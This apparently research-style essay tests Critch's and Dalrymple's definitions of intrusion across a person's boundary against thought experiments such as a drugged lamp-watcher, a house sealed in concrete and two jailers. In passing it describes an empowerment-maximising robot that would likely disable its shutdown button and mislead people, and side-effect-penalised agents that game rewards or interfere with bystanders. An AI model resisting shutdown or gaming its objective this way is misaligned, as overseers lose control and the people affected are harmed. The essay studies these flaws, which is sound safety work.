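The middle row shows how the two proposals are related. Its two figures average 0.76 bits, which equals the infiltration for an unlit lamp when the person gets the drug half the time. *Directed Information Graphs* (2012) contains a more general result. If we predict one process from its own past, then also using another process's past reduces the expected log loss by the directed information, a standard measure of how much one process influences another over time. Dalrymple's measure becomes Critch's if we keep refitting the bounded model to whatever is happening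 to the person and average over everything that happens.

Statisticians already estimate such averages from data. In *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, Barnett and Bossomaier (2012) compare a full model, in which one process can influence another, with a restricted model, in which it cannot. They prove that, for a broad class of models, the difference in fit converges to the true amount of influence as the record grows. They also provide a significance test, because in a short record the full model fits better even when there is no influence, since it has more parameters.

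Their method would be hard to apply to people. By their formula, the full model has 1,998 extra numbers to estimate even for a belief with two possible values, in surroundings with a thousand possible states and one step of memory. The method also needs a long record in which the same patterns recur. There is no such record for an unprecedented act, so we could calculate its excess only if we already had a good concrete model of its effects.

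Refitting also fails when an intruder is systematic. Suppose someone injects the person with the drug whenever the lamp is off and never when it is on. You can then tell from what the person sees whether they have had the drug, so a refitted bounded model predicts their beliefs as well as the augmented one does, and the excess is zero.

*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) distinguishes between ignoring a causal arrow, as the refitted model does, and cutting it. Cutting an arrow means replacing the input it carries with random input. In our example, the random injections would be as frequent as the real ones but unrelated to the lamp. The arrow's strength is the divergence between the real probabilities and those after the cut, about 0.45 bits here. This measure therefore detects the systematic intruder, but it is still zero for a person who always gets the drug, because the random injections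 would then be constant too. Detecting that case requires a bounded model of the undrugged person, and so a decision about which condition is normal.

### Damage, and inputs outside the normal range

In the same comment, Dalrymple writes that ordinary speech does not pierce a boundary. A sound does if it causes damage, meaning "internal state changes that are not well-modelled as mental states", or if it exceeds the "operating conditions". Engineers use this term for the range of temperatures, voltages and other inputs within which a device works as specified. A person's senses also work normally only within some range of inputs.

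Dalrymple presents these cases as applications of his definition. But a model can fail because it lacks an arrow or because a person has entered a state that its variables do not describe, and the formula treats these failures very differently.

Suppose an explosion concusses the person watching the lamp. From then on, their belief matches what they see only half the time. The model has variables for beliefs and perceptions but none for brain tissue, so it cannot represent the injury. The bounded model's average loss rises from 0.47 bits before the explosion to 1.74 bits afterwards. This looks like the kind of error that Dalrymple wants to count as damage.

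However, the augmented model does no better once the explosion is over. Suppose its extra arrows run from the surroundings at one moment to the person's belief at the next. The surroundings are now back to normal and carry no information about the injury, so the augmented model's loss is also 1.74 bits. The subtraction therefore removes the error that should count, and the excess is zero.

Dalrymple allows "arbitrary causal dependencies" across the boundary, so we could add arrows from the explosion to every later belief. The augmented model would then give each belief a probability of 0.5 and lose 1 bit, leaving an excess of 0.74 bits. This works only if the modeller has included a variable for the cause of the injury. If the modelled surroundings contain only the lamp, we can't add arrows from the explosion, and the same would be true of a poison that nobody had thought to include. We could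 instead refit the augmented model's account of how the person thinks after each act, but the excess would then include any change in how they think, such as the effects of a good education.

Dropping the subtraction and counting every rise in the bounded model's error would be simpler, but it would classify the failed predictions in the cholesterol example as intrusions, although nobody has intruded on the patient. The subtraction rightly removes that error, because an augmented model that also relies on total cholesterol makes it too. But it wrongly removes the error in the concussion example, which also arises because both models treat different physical states as the same. The formula cannot distinguish an error caused by a crude variable from one caused by damage to a person.

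The usual mathematics of abstraction, as in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), requires every brain state to have a counterpart in the simple model. The modeller must therefore either classify an unconscious person as believing that the lamp is on or that it is off, or add a third value, such as "unconscious". With the third value, the formula can register the explosion, because the augmented model can include an arrow from the explosion to unconsciousness. But the modeller has then decided which brain states count as damage before applying the definition.

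Recent experiments show that a test can easily miss influences that the variables leave out. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a computer processor. They paired each system with a correct simple explanation and deliberately faulty versions, then tested more than thirty measures of whether an explanation was valid. In six further tests with subtler faults, versions of their own measure that intervened only on variables represented in the simple explanation missed the fault twice. Versions that also disturbed the remaining details with random noise passed all six tests.

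For a model of a person, this would mean trying out changes in blood chemistry as well as in the lamp. Méloux and colleagues scored one explanation at a time, so they did not directly test Dalrymple's subtraction. But an augmented model leaves out the same details as the bounded one, so it can share the resulting errors.

In one of the six tests, the random noise sometimes pushed the system into states it would not normally reach, where even the correct explanation scored badly. A model of a person would fail in the same way if we tested it on someone at the bottom of the sea. Someone therefore has to decide which disturbances are a fair test, and that means deciding what the operating conditions are.

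### Three ways to fix the operating conditions

In his answer about free food, Dalrymple explains "operating conditions" as "not 'out-of-distribution'", meaning similar to the situations that the model was built to describe. An input would then be within range if it is statistically typical. But many rare experiences are harmless, such as watching a total solar eclipse, and many harmful ones are common, such as breathing smog in a polluted city. In the last row of the table above, the drug itself is typical. Typicality also depends on how much detail we use to describe a situation. Described in enough detail, every moment of a person's life is unprecedented, so somebody has to choose which details to ignore before calling anything typical.

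Dalrymple asks whether the effect of advertising is "well modelled" by an abstraction of typical human interactions. This suggests that the operating conditions are the range in which the abstraction predicts well, which is circular. Saying that an act pushes someone outside the operating conditions would only mean that the model has started to predict badly, which the definition already covers. This reading could even excuse intrusions, because a modeller could dismiss every failed prediction as outside the model's range, much as a manufacturer can refuse to replace a phone that someone used underwater.

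Setting the range in advance avoids the circularity. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) defines abstraction error relative to a stated set of environments and interventions, and combines the errors across them. But the modeller has to supply this set, and the theory does not determine which environments are acceptable for a human being. Low prediction error is also a doubtful sign that a person is all right, since someone under general anaesthetic is much easier to predict than someone awake.

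A third approach is to define the operating conditions as the states and inputs that keep a person within their "viability set". Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use this term for the states in which a system can continue to maintain itself. The definition is not circular, because whether someone stays alive does not depend on how well a model predicts them. It also suits a project that tries to avoid relying on preferences. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to identify the information that matters to an organism without assigning it goals from outside, and they argue that continued existence is necessary for almost any goal.

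It is hard to say which states belong to the set. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in 2 to the power of 46 million arrangements of the atoms in a single *E. coli* bacterium is alive. Nobody can list the living arrangements, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy as a substitute. Entropy measures how widely a system's probability is spread over its possible states. If the probability is spread very widely, little of it can fall within the tiny set of living states, so low entropy is necessary for survival. They acknowledge that it is not sufficient, because the probability may be concentrated on the wrong states. They also note that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low without remaining the same kind of thing.

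Low entropy can even make an intrusion look like an improvement. Half the time, an undrugged person believes the lamp is on, and the other half they believe it is off, so their belief has an entropy of 1 bit. If they are always drugged, they always believe the lamp is on, and the entropy falls to zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply their measure to an organism's whole physical state, where a single belief would make little difference. But a person can still become more orderly by losing the ability to respond to the world.

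Kolchinsky and Wolpert also have to choose a timescale. In one example, birds have hidden food and remember where it is. Moving the birds to random places does them no immediate harm, but they become more likely to die within a year because they cannot find the food. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest anything from about 100 milliseconds to 100 years. They stress that the scientist chooses the measure of viability, though they think it may be possible in principle to derive one objectively.

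Biologists are still far from doing so. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, found that computer models of cells either leave the conditions for death unclear or impose them by hand. In one model of *E. coli*, for example, a cell dies when a hole in its wall passes a critical size. The limit is less clear in real cells, some of which recover from events that biologists used to consider points of no return. McShaffrey and colleagues would prefer to derive the limits of life from the processes by which a cell continually rebuilds itself. So far, researchers have done this only in very simple artificial worlds, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off depending on their neighbours. They can work out which surroundings allow a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, to survive the next step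 and which destroy it.

A person can also be alive but certain to die. McShaffrey and colleagues separate the states from which a system will survive from those in which it is still alive but on course to break down. Someone who has just swallowed a slow poison is still in the viability set, so a definition of harm would need the smaller set of states from which the person will recover. Recovery may depend on whether an antidote is nearby, so we cannot describe this set by looking at the person alone.

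Even a complete theory of viability would cover only some of the cases that Dalrymple has in mind. It would count a fatal explosion as exceeding the operating conditions, but not the lamp drug, which doesn't threaten survival. The excess-error test does detect the drug. Both tests can miss a concussion that permanently impairs someone's judgement without endangering their life, because the person remains viable and the subtraction cancels the error.

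## Confinement: enclosing a house in concrete with someone inside

Suppose a builder pours concrete over a house while its owner sleeps inside. The builder leaves pipes for air, water, food and electricity, so she is in no physical danger. Nobody touches her, and her senses work normally. When she wakes, she sees concrete behind every window, pushes at the front door and feels that it won't move. Almost everyone would say the builder has seriously wronged her.

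### Why infiltration does not register the wall

The owner perceives the concrete when it reflects light into her eyes and presses back as she pushes. Once we know what she senses, knowing about the concrete doesn't help us predict what she will think or try next, so infiltration is zero. The concrete also stops her from walking to the street, but that changes what her actions do to the world, and Critch's formula has no term for such changes. Exfiltration doesn't capture the confinement either, because a wall does not reveal her thoughts.

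The concrete probably lowers infiltration, because it keeps out germs and radiation that would otherwise reach the person inside without her perceiving them. An AI system whose only aim was to keep infiltration low would therefore have a reason to enclose her house in concrete.

At Critch's level of physical detail, the door stops her arm by pressing on her skin, and that pressure belongs to perception. With short time steps, the influence therefore takes the permitted route, through perception. This holds even if we count "walking into the street" as one of her actions to try to make the wall interfere with an action directly.

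Someone in the forum discussion also suggested that the answer depends on how far out the membrane extends and how much of the law it includes. Critch counts the fence around a family's yard as a boundary, and the builder would have to cross it to pour the concrete. But a high wall built just outside the fence would confine the owner equally well without crossing any boundary.

### Dalrymple's answer and the missing variable

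Dalrymple answered that the concrete would "probably" pierce the boundary. He explained that the usual abstraction of where people are gives them "substantial ability to affect their position" by walking between nearby streets. The concrete removes that ability, so the abstraction starts to predict badly. This reason fits the case much better than anything in the infiltration formula, because it concerns what the owner can do.

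Suppose the model assigns probability 0.95 to a person reaching a nearby place they set out for. If an ordinary person succeeds at that rate, the model's average loss is 0.29 bits per trip. Once the concrete has set, the person inside fails on every attempt, and the loss on each attempt is log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits.

Now suppose another modeller adds a variable for whether the way is clear. This model predicts that someone whose way is blocked will stay where they are. The owner does stay, so the loss is zero, and confinement has made her easier to predict than before. The second model is also better by ordinary standards. Whether the concrete raises the prediction error therefore depends on whether the model includes obstacles.

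MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, accept that their account of agency similarly depends on the choice of model. In their example, Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn. If his sprinkler broke, he would have no agency relative to a model containing only the sprinkler and the grass, although he could still walk around his garden. This dependence is harmless if the purpose is to describe Mr Jones, but it is more troubling in a definition of intrusion, because a builder could escape blame by choosing a different model.

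These figures give the simple model's total error. Dalrymple's definition uses only the amount by which that error exceeds the augmented model's. Both models have the same variables, so the result depends on what those variables are and which side of the boundary they are on. The table gives the loss in bits when the owner first tries to leave.

| Variables in the model | Bounded model | Augmented model | Excess |
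|---|---|---|---|
| No variable for obstacles | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Obstacles included, location counted as part of the surroundings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacles included, location counted as one of her actions | 4.3 | 0 | 4.3 |

Without a variable for obstacles, the augmented model cannot predict the failure, so it does as badly as the bounded one. If the model includes obstacles and treats her location as part of the surroundings, the arrow from obstacle to location lies entirely outside her. The bounded model can therefore include that arrow, and both models predict the failure. The arrow crosses the boundary and produces an excess only if her location counts as something she does, like raising an arm.

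Dalrymple refers to people affecting their own position, which suggests the reading in the last row. That reading gives the verdict he wants, but the excess may not last. Once the owner has seen the concrete, the bounded model can use her perception of it to predict that she will stay indoors, and the excess returns to zero.

The reading also counts many people as intruders. A council that closes a footbridge causes the same 4.3 bits of excess for each walker who had not heard about it. So does a neighbour who locks their own front door, if the model predicts that people can usually walk into the houses next door. To exclude the neighbour, the modeller has to limit the model's predictions about access to places that people can normally reach. The list of those places could come from law and custom, or from records of where people actually go. But in a town where most people were confined,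 confinement would count as normal according to the records.

### Locke's locked room

A person can also be confined without ever finding out. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke imagines that somebody carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he has been longing to see, then locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays willingly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* explains, Locke considers the man's staying voluntary, because it results from his own will, but does not consider him free. For Locke, a person is free only if they would act if they chose to act and would refrain if they chose to refrain, and this man would fail if he chose to leave.

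The lock makes no difference to a model that predicts only what the man actually does. The model predicts that someone who wants to stay in a room will stay there, and he does. Locke also describes the opposite case, a prisoner whose chains are off and whose prison doors are open, but who stays because the night is dark or he has nowhere else to sleep. Locke calls this prisoner perfectly at liberty. An observer would see a man who does not leave in both cases, and could predict both men equally well.

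The difference appears only if we test the model on an action that neither man takes. Suppose we intervene to set each man's choice to "leave". The simple model gives each a 0.95 chance of getting out. This is accurate for the prisoner, but the model loses 4.3 bits on the man behind the locked door. As with the drugged person watching the lamp, prediction error reveals the intrusion only if it includes errors about interventions.

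The same is true of the house in concrete. If the owner tries to leave twenty times on the first day and then gives up, the simple model loses about 86 bits that day and nothing from failed attempts afterwards. Someone who counted only observed errors would conclude that the intrusion ended when she stopped trying to leave.

Unlike Locke's man, she knows that she cannot leave. He does not know this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* point out, so he could still decide to go and discover the lock. In the later editions of the *Essay*, Locke held that we can will only what we take to be in our power, so by his account she can wish to leave but can no longer will it. We can still use a causal model to predict what would happen if she tried, but once she has given up, watching her will never provide evidence for that prediction.

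Locke's example supports the attempt to define intrusion without preferences. The man wants to stay where he is, so locking him in does not count as intrusion under a definition based on satisfied preferences. A defender of preferences could reply that the man would object if he knew about the lock. That is probably true of most people, but it replaces his actual preference with one he would have under other conditions, and somebody has to choose those conditions.

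### Measuring control directly

Locke's two-way power has a mathematical relative. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), were looking for a single quantity that any animal or robot might usefully try to increase. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. Their measure, empowerment, treats an agent's actions as messages that the agent sends through the world to its own senses:

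Empowerment = max I( Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ )

The A's are a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is mutual information, in bits as before. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence. In later work, S is often the state of the world instead.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) notes that in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. If the owner can get to any of eight places, including her own house, she has 3 bits of control over where she is. Once the house is enclosed in concrete with her inside, she can be only there, so she has 0 bits. This calculation does not require a model of a typical person, and the result is the same whether or not she tries the door.

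Taking the maximum is essential. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks actions uniformly at random, its choices carry only about 0.08 bits of information about the outcome. The maximum is 1 bit, the right figure for two options, because the agent could choose the last action half the time. Locke's man, who always stays, is an extreme case. His actual behaviour carries no information whether or not the door is locked, but the maximum is 1 bit when it is unlocked and zero when it is locked.

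*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of an agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. The man in the locked room wrongly believes he can leave, so he has 1 bit of subjective control over whether he leaves and no objective control. Someone who wrongly believes that an open door is locked has 1 bit of objective control and no subjective control.

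Empowerment still depends on which variables we choose. The owner can walk between rooms, switch lamps on and off and change television channels, and all of these add to her empowerment if the state includes them. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) suggests fixing a resolution, below which differences between states do not count. If each of the eight places contains a thousand distinguishable spots, the owner's empowerment falls from about 13 bits to about 10 when the concrete sets. The loss is 3 bits whether we count spots or only places, so it is a better guide to her confinement than the remaining total, which can make her appear to have plenty of control.

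The time horizon also matters, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* criticises empowerment for requiring an arbitrary one. Over a two-second horizon, the concrete barely reduces the owner's empowerment, because she could not have reached the street in that time anyway.

A jailer could make up for the lost 3 bits of empowerment by giving the prisoner a panel of useless switches. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that there is no limit to how much empowerment can be added this way. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. In one arrangement, the person can flip any of seven useless switches or do nothing at each move. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 different histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, although the person cannot achieve any of the goals. In the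 other, the switches are dead but the person can achieve whichever goal they choose, and empowerment is only 3.7 bits.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this problem by counting goals instead of states. They take a wide range of things a person might want, estimate the probability that the person would achieve each one if they tried, square the probabilities, add them up and take the logarithm. They suggest squaring to favour reliable options over uncertain ones. Before the concrete is poured, the owner has one goal she is certain to achieve, staying at home, and seven that she would each achieve with probability 0.95. Her total is 2.9 bits, ignoring the paper's discount for delay. Afterwards she has only the certain goal, and the total is zero. The switches add nothing unless flipping them is on the list of goals. The definition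 therefore depends on goals again, but the list covers what anyone might want, so nobody has to find out what this owner wants.

### A locked cabinet and a child near a road

Empowerment falls whenever an option is closed, whatever the option was. Someone who can take any one of seven medicines in a bathroom cabinet, or none, has eight options and 3 bits of control. A lock on the cabinet removes all 3 bits, just as the concrete did, even if the person is suicidal or two years old. Holding a toddler's hand beside a busy road also reduces the toddler's empowerment, because the toddler can reach fewer places.

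The danger of the road doesn't affect this calculation, because empowerment is a maximum over ways of acting, including those that avoid the road. Giving an agent another action can therefore never reduce its empowerment. Heitzig and Potham add up power over time and use a forecast of what the person will probably do. They expect that a robot guided by their measure would give someone the means of self-harm only if it believed the person would most probably not use them for that, because an injured or dead person has less power later.

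This explains why we lock the cabinet, but it would also justify confining adults to avoid very small risks. Suppose that holding a toddler's hand removes 1 bit of the toddler's options for ten minutes, while death would remove 3 bits for seventy years, or about 3.7 million periods of ten minutes. If we add up bits over time, we should hold the toddler's hand whenever the risk of death exceeds about one in 11 million. That seems reasonable, but by the same sum, if an adult has forty years left to live, we should lock them indoors for ten minutes whenever going out carries a risk of death above about one in 2 million. Heitzig and Potham discount the future and penalise severe losses of power more heavily, so their thresholds would differ, but their robot would face the same trade-off. Most people think that adults, unlike toddlers, may take risks with their own lives, and a sum of future options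 does not include that difference.

### Control as a goal for machines

Researchers have begun to give such measures to AI systems as goals. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) simulated a small grid where a person was shut behind a locked door that only a robot could open. The robot was not told where the person wanted to go, and its only goal was to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

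Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining several people's power is meant to protect anyone's last remaining choice. If one person falls from 1 bit to zero, no gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for the loss. But under the formula, raising two other people from 1 bit each to anything above 2 bits each would justify walling the first person in. They also expect some unwelcome behaviour from their robot. It would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help, and it might mislead people about one another when false beliefs helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

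Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained it to complete predictable text and to stop where the text became hard to predict, on the assumption that unpredictable text marks a real decision for the programmer. The 18 participants in their study preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. The assistant never estimates how much control a programmer has, so the result supports the method more than it supports empowerment as a measure.

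Increasing one person's control can confine somebody else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained assistants to help the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under an assistant that acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The figure was 96% for those trained to infer the user's goal and serve it, and 27% for those trained to increase the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference.

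Their version of empowerment uses the actions that people actually take, instead of maximizing over the ways they could act. They illustrate it with two agents in locked rooms, and say that the one with a key has more empowerment even if it chooses not to leave. But by their formula, an agent that was certain never to use the key would gain no empowerment from having it, so the measure would not detect that Locke's man is confined.

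In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it there, because freeing the bystander never helped the user. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because they compare the assistant with one that acts at random, which would sometimes move the box. If they compared it with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would be no worse off.

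## Adding walls around someone already imprisoned

A week after the first builder finishes, a second one pours another layer of concrete around the same house, with the owner still inside. Dalrymple also wrote in his January 2024 comment that more concrete creates no additional prediction error if a person is already "effectively imprisoned". The second builder therefore does not pierce the boundary.

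This follows from the word "counterfactually" in his definition. An act intrudes only if it raises the excess error above what it would otherwise have been. Take the model used to detect the first wall, which gives the owner a 0.95 chance of reaching the street whenever she sets out. For simplicity, suppose it still gives her that chance after she has seen the concrete. Every attempt then fails and produces 4.3 bits of excess error, whether there is one wall or two. The second builder's score is the difference between the two cases, which is zero.

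The word "effectively" also matters, because the first wall may be imperfect. Suppose it has a weak spot that gives the owner a one-in-twenty chance of getting out. The excess error is then 3.8 bits per attempt. A second wall that covers the weak spot raises it to 4.3, so the second builder intrudes by half a bit. Few prisons are perfect, so most extra walls would count as a small intrusion.

Judging acts by the difference they make avoids counting harmless acts as intrusions. The model predicts the imprisoned owner badly all day, including while a postman leaves letters outside and a painter touches up the concrete, and neither of them has intruded on her. But this method also ignores her captivity. An AI system that obeyed the definition perfectly would have no reason to let her out, and it could help guard her as long as its help made no difference. The second builder also scores the same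 as the painter. He may do the owner no further harm, but knowingly sealing in a trapped person shows contempt for her autonomy, which Dalrymple also wanted to protect.

### Two jailers

The subtraction gives a stranger result when two people confine someone at once. Suppose a woman is asleep in a room at the end of a corridor with an inner and an outer door. One jailer locks the inner door at the same moment that another, who doesn't know about the first, locks the outer one. If the first jailer had done nothing, the outer door would still have held her, so his act adds no error. The same is true of the second jailer. Each scores zero, although she cannot get out and nobody else has done anything. If we treat the two locks as a single act, the score is 4.3 bits.

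A rule applied to each agent separately would therefore allow two agents to do together what it forbids each to do alone. It would also excuse someone who locked one door knowing that someone else was about to lock another.

Philosophers call this symmetric overdetermination, which *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) describes as two independent events that are each directly sufficient for an outcome. Andreas and Günther (2022) point out that it is a problem for theories of causation that follow David Lewis. Those theories ask what would happen if the supposed cause were absent, and here the effect would happen anyway. The same problem affects the legal "but-for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without the act.

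### Testing an act while holding other facts fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a way round the but-for test in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Their definitions concern actual causation, meaning whether one particular event caused another. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offered a simpler version. An event is a cause under the modified definition if it meets three conditions:

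1. The event and the effect both happened.
2. If we hold some set of other facts as they actually were and change the event, the effect disappears. (The set may be empty, which gives the but-for test.)
3. The event contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

Halpern uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The but-for test therefore wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, whatever facts we hold fixed.

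For the two jailers, the simplest causal model has a variable for each lock and one for whether the woman is confined, which she is if either door is locked. If we hold the outer door locked, as it actually was, and unlock the inner one, she is still confined. So under the modified definition, neither lock is a cause by itself. The two locks together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause", which Halpern says is often what people mean by a cause in ordinary language. The 2001 and 2005 versions count each lock as a cause, because they also let us imagine the other door unlocked.

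We could therefore amend Dalrymple's definition so that an act intrudes if it is a cause, or part of a cause, of the excess error. Both jailers would then intrude, at least in this model. But Halpern shows that adding variables can change the answer. When the woman walks down the corridor, the inner door stops her, so she never reaches the outer one. If the model includes a variable for which door stops her, the jailers are in the same position as Suzy and Billy. The inner jailer causes her confinement, and the outer jailer is not part of the cause. For a rescuer coming in from the street, the outer door comes first and the answers are reversed.

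Halpern considers this sensitivity a feature, because putting the mechanism into the model suggests that we care about it. That seems reasonable for his example of explaining a forest fire, but it is much less reasonable for deciding who has imprisoned someone, since a jailer could escape blame by choosing the farther door.

The amendment also overturns Dalrymple's verdict on the extra concrete. Once both layers have set, either would hold the owner without the other, like the two locks, so if both jailers intrude, the second builder does too. The owner was already confined when the second builder came, but a similar delay between the jailers wouldn't seem to excuse the later one. If the outer jailer had locked up an hour after the inner one, the inner jailer alone would have caused that hour of confinement, but by morning the doors would be exactly as they were in the original story. It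 would be odd to hold both jailers responsible for the morning in the original story but only the inner jailer in this version. By the same reasoning, the second builder shares responsibility for every day after the second layer sets. Many people would accept that conclusion, but Dalrymple's definition rules it out.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) bases a definition of harm on the modified account. In one example, a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp when rebels were about to kill everyone there. Most people would say that the drone harmed the refugees, even though they would have died either way. The definition also needs a default level of welfare to compare the outcome with. Beckers and colleagues claim only that using causal models requires people to state their assumptions, not that the models settle such cases. They concede that deciding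 whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general, but expect little trouble in practice because their models will have few variables. Dalrymple's comparison, however, uses a concrete model of the physical world, which has a great many variables.

There is also no single agreed definition to adopt. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the idea of holding actual facts fixed to a more abstract setting. Andreas and Günther have published several rival definitions, and *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* argues that their 2025 proposal is equivalent to one from 2024.

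### Fitting the model to a prisoner

The calculations above, like Dalrymple's answer, use a model of how people typically move around. A modeller who wanted accurate predictions about one person might use that person's history instead. If that person has spent his whole life in one cell, his captivity then causes almost no error in the model's predictions.

Suppose the prisoner has tried the door 98 times and never got out. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a chance from a track record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives his next attempt a 1% chance of success. When that attempt fails, the excess error is about 0.01 bits. If somebody then unlocks the cell and he gets out on 95% of his attempts, the excess error averages 6.0 bits. Releasing him therefore counts as a bigger intrusion than walling in the owner of the house, which scored 4.3 bits. The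 result gets worse the longer he is held, because after 998 failed attempts his release would score 9.2 bits.

The drugged person watching the lamp raised the same problem, since a model fitted to the drugged state made leaving them alone look like the intrusion. Using one fixed model of a typical person avoids this, but gives too little weight to people who can do less than most. A bedridden man who manages to get outside one time in twenty has the same numbers as the owner behind the wall with the weak spot, so locking him in scores half a bit, compared with 4.3 bits for a healthy person.

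### Closing the doors one at a time

Refitting also allows someone to confine a person slowly without producing much excess error. Suppose a guardian restricts an old man's movements over nineteen months, so that his chance of getting where he wants to go falls by five percentage points a month, from 95% to zero. If the modeller refits the model every month, each new restriction looks like a small departure from normal. No step produces more than 0.08 bits of excess error, and all nineteen add up to 0.29 bits. Locking him in all at once would have produced 4.3 bits. As the steps get smaller, the total approaches zero.

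If the model stays fixed, though, the monthly increases add up to the full 4.3 bits no matter how the guardian divides them. The loophole therefore comes from updating what counts as normal, and a modeller who kept revising the "operating conditions" would create the same loophole. The model doesn't need updating just because people move house, fall ill and grow old, since the comparison with what would otherwise have happened already removes changes that were coming anyway. Even with a fixed model, a practical rule would probably ignore very small intrusions. The guardian's steps average 0.23 bits each, so the rule would need to keep a running total to catch them.

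Researchers met a related problem when they tried to stop AI systems from causing unwanted side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalised a simulated agent for moving its world away from a baseline. One of the baselines they compared was the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This baseline can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it falls off the end and breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by projecting what would happen with and without the latest action, assuming the agent did nothing afterwards, and comparing the two futures at every step. The same fix would detect a jailer who sets a time lock to close next week. It would not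 help the old man if the modeller kept refitting the model, because each restriction takes effect at once.

A baseline in which the agent never acts has a different flaw. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent could collect the reward and then avoid further penalties by putting the vase back to be smashed. Similarly, someone who frees a prisoner on Monday and locks them up again on Tuesday has left them where they would have been anyway, so this baseline does not count Tuesday's act as an intrusion. Compared only with doing nothing on Tuesday, Tuesday's act scores the full 4.3 bits, which is surely the better answer.

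### Four baselines compared

The table shows whether three acts count as intrusions on a man who has been in a cell since birth. The second row uses a model fitted to the man's own past. The other rows use a fixed model of a typical person and differ in what his situation is compared with.

| Baseline | New concrete | Continued captivity | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | no | no, if the lock needs no further action | no |
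| This person's past | no | no | yes |
| The typical human | yes | yes | no |
| A world without other agents | yes | yes | no |

If intrusion is measured against a baseline of doing nothing, a jailer who has to bolt the door every night commits a new intrusion each time, while one whose door locks itself commits none after the first day.

In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) defends the past as a baseline for harm, arguing that an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off than before. Zhou is concerned with well-being, so releasing the man would not normally count as harming him. It counts as an intrusion in the table because the table measures prediction error. But if we apply Zhou's account literally, keeping the man in the cell where he was born does not harm him either, because he has never been better off. A baseline in the past can also lead an AI system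 to interfere with other people. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent penalised for departures from the starting state took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry diner could eat it. Such an agent might also stop somebody else from releasing the prisoner.

Comparing the man with a typical human gives the answers most people would want, but for the wrong reason. He is less free than most people whatever anyone does that day, so pouring concrete, painting the wall and bringing him lunch all score 4.3 bits. The comparison shows that he is confined but not who confines him. Zhou draws a similar distinction between an event that harms a person and the person's suffering harm.

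A world without other agents removes all the jailers and builders, so two jailers can no longer excuse each other. It treats natural obstacles sensibly, because a rockfall that traps someone in a cave would have happened anyway. But it also removes everything people do for one another. Without other people, a woman who cannot walk would have no wheelchair, so taking hers away would not count as an intrusion. The man in the cell would not have survived infancy, so it is hard to say what he would otherwise be free to do.

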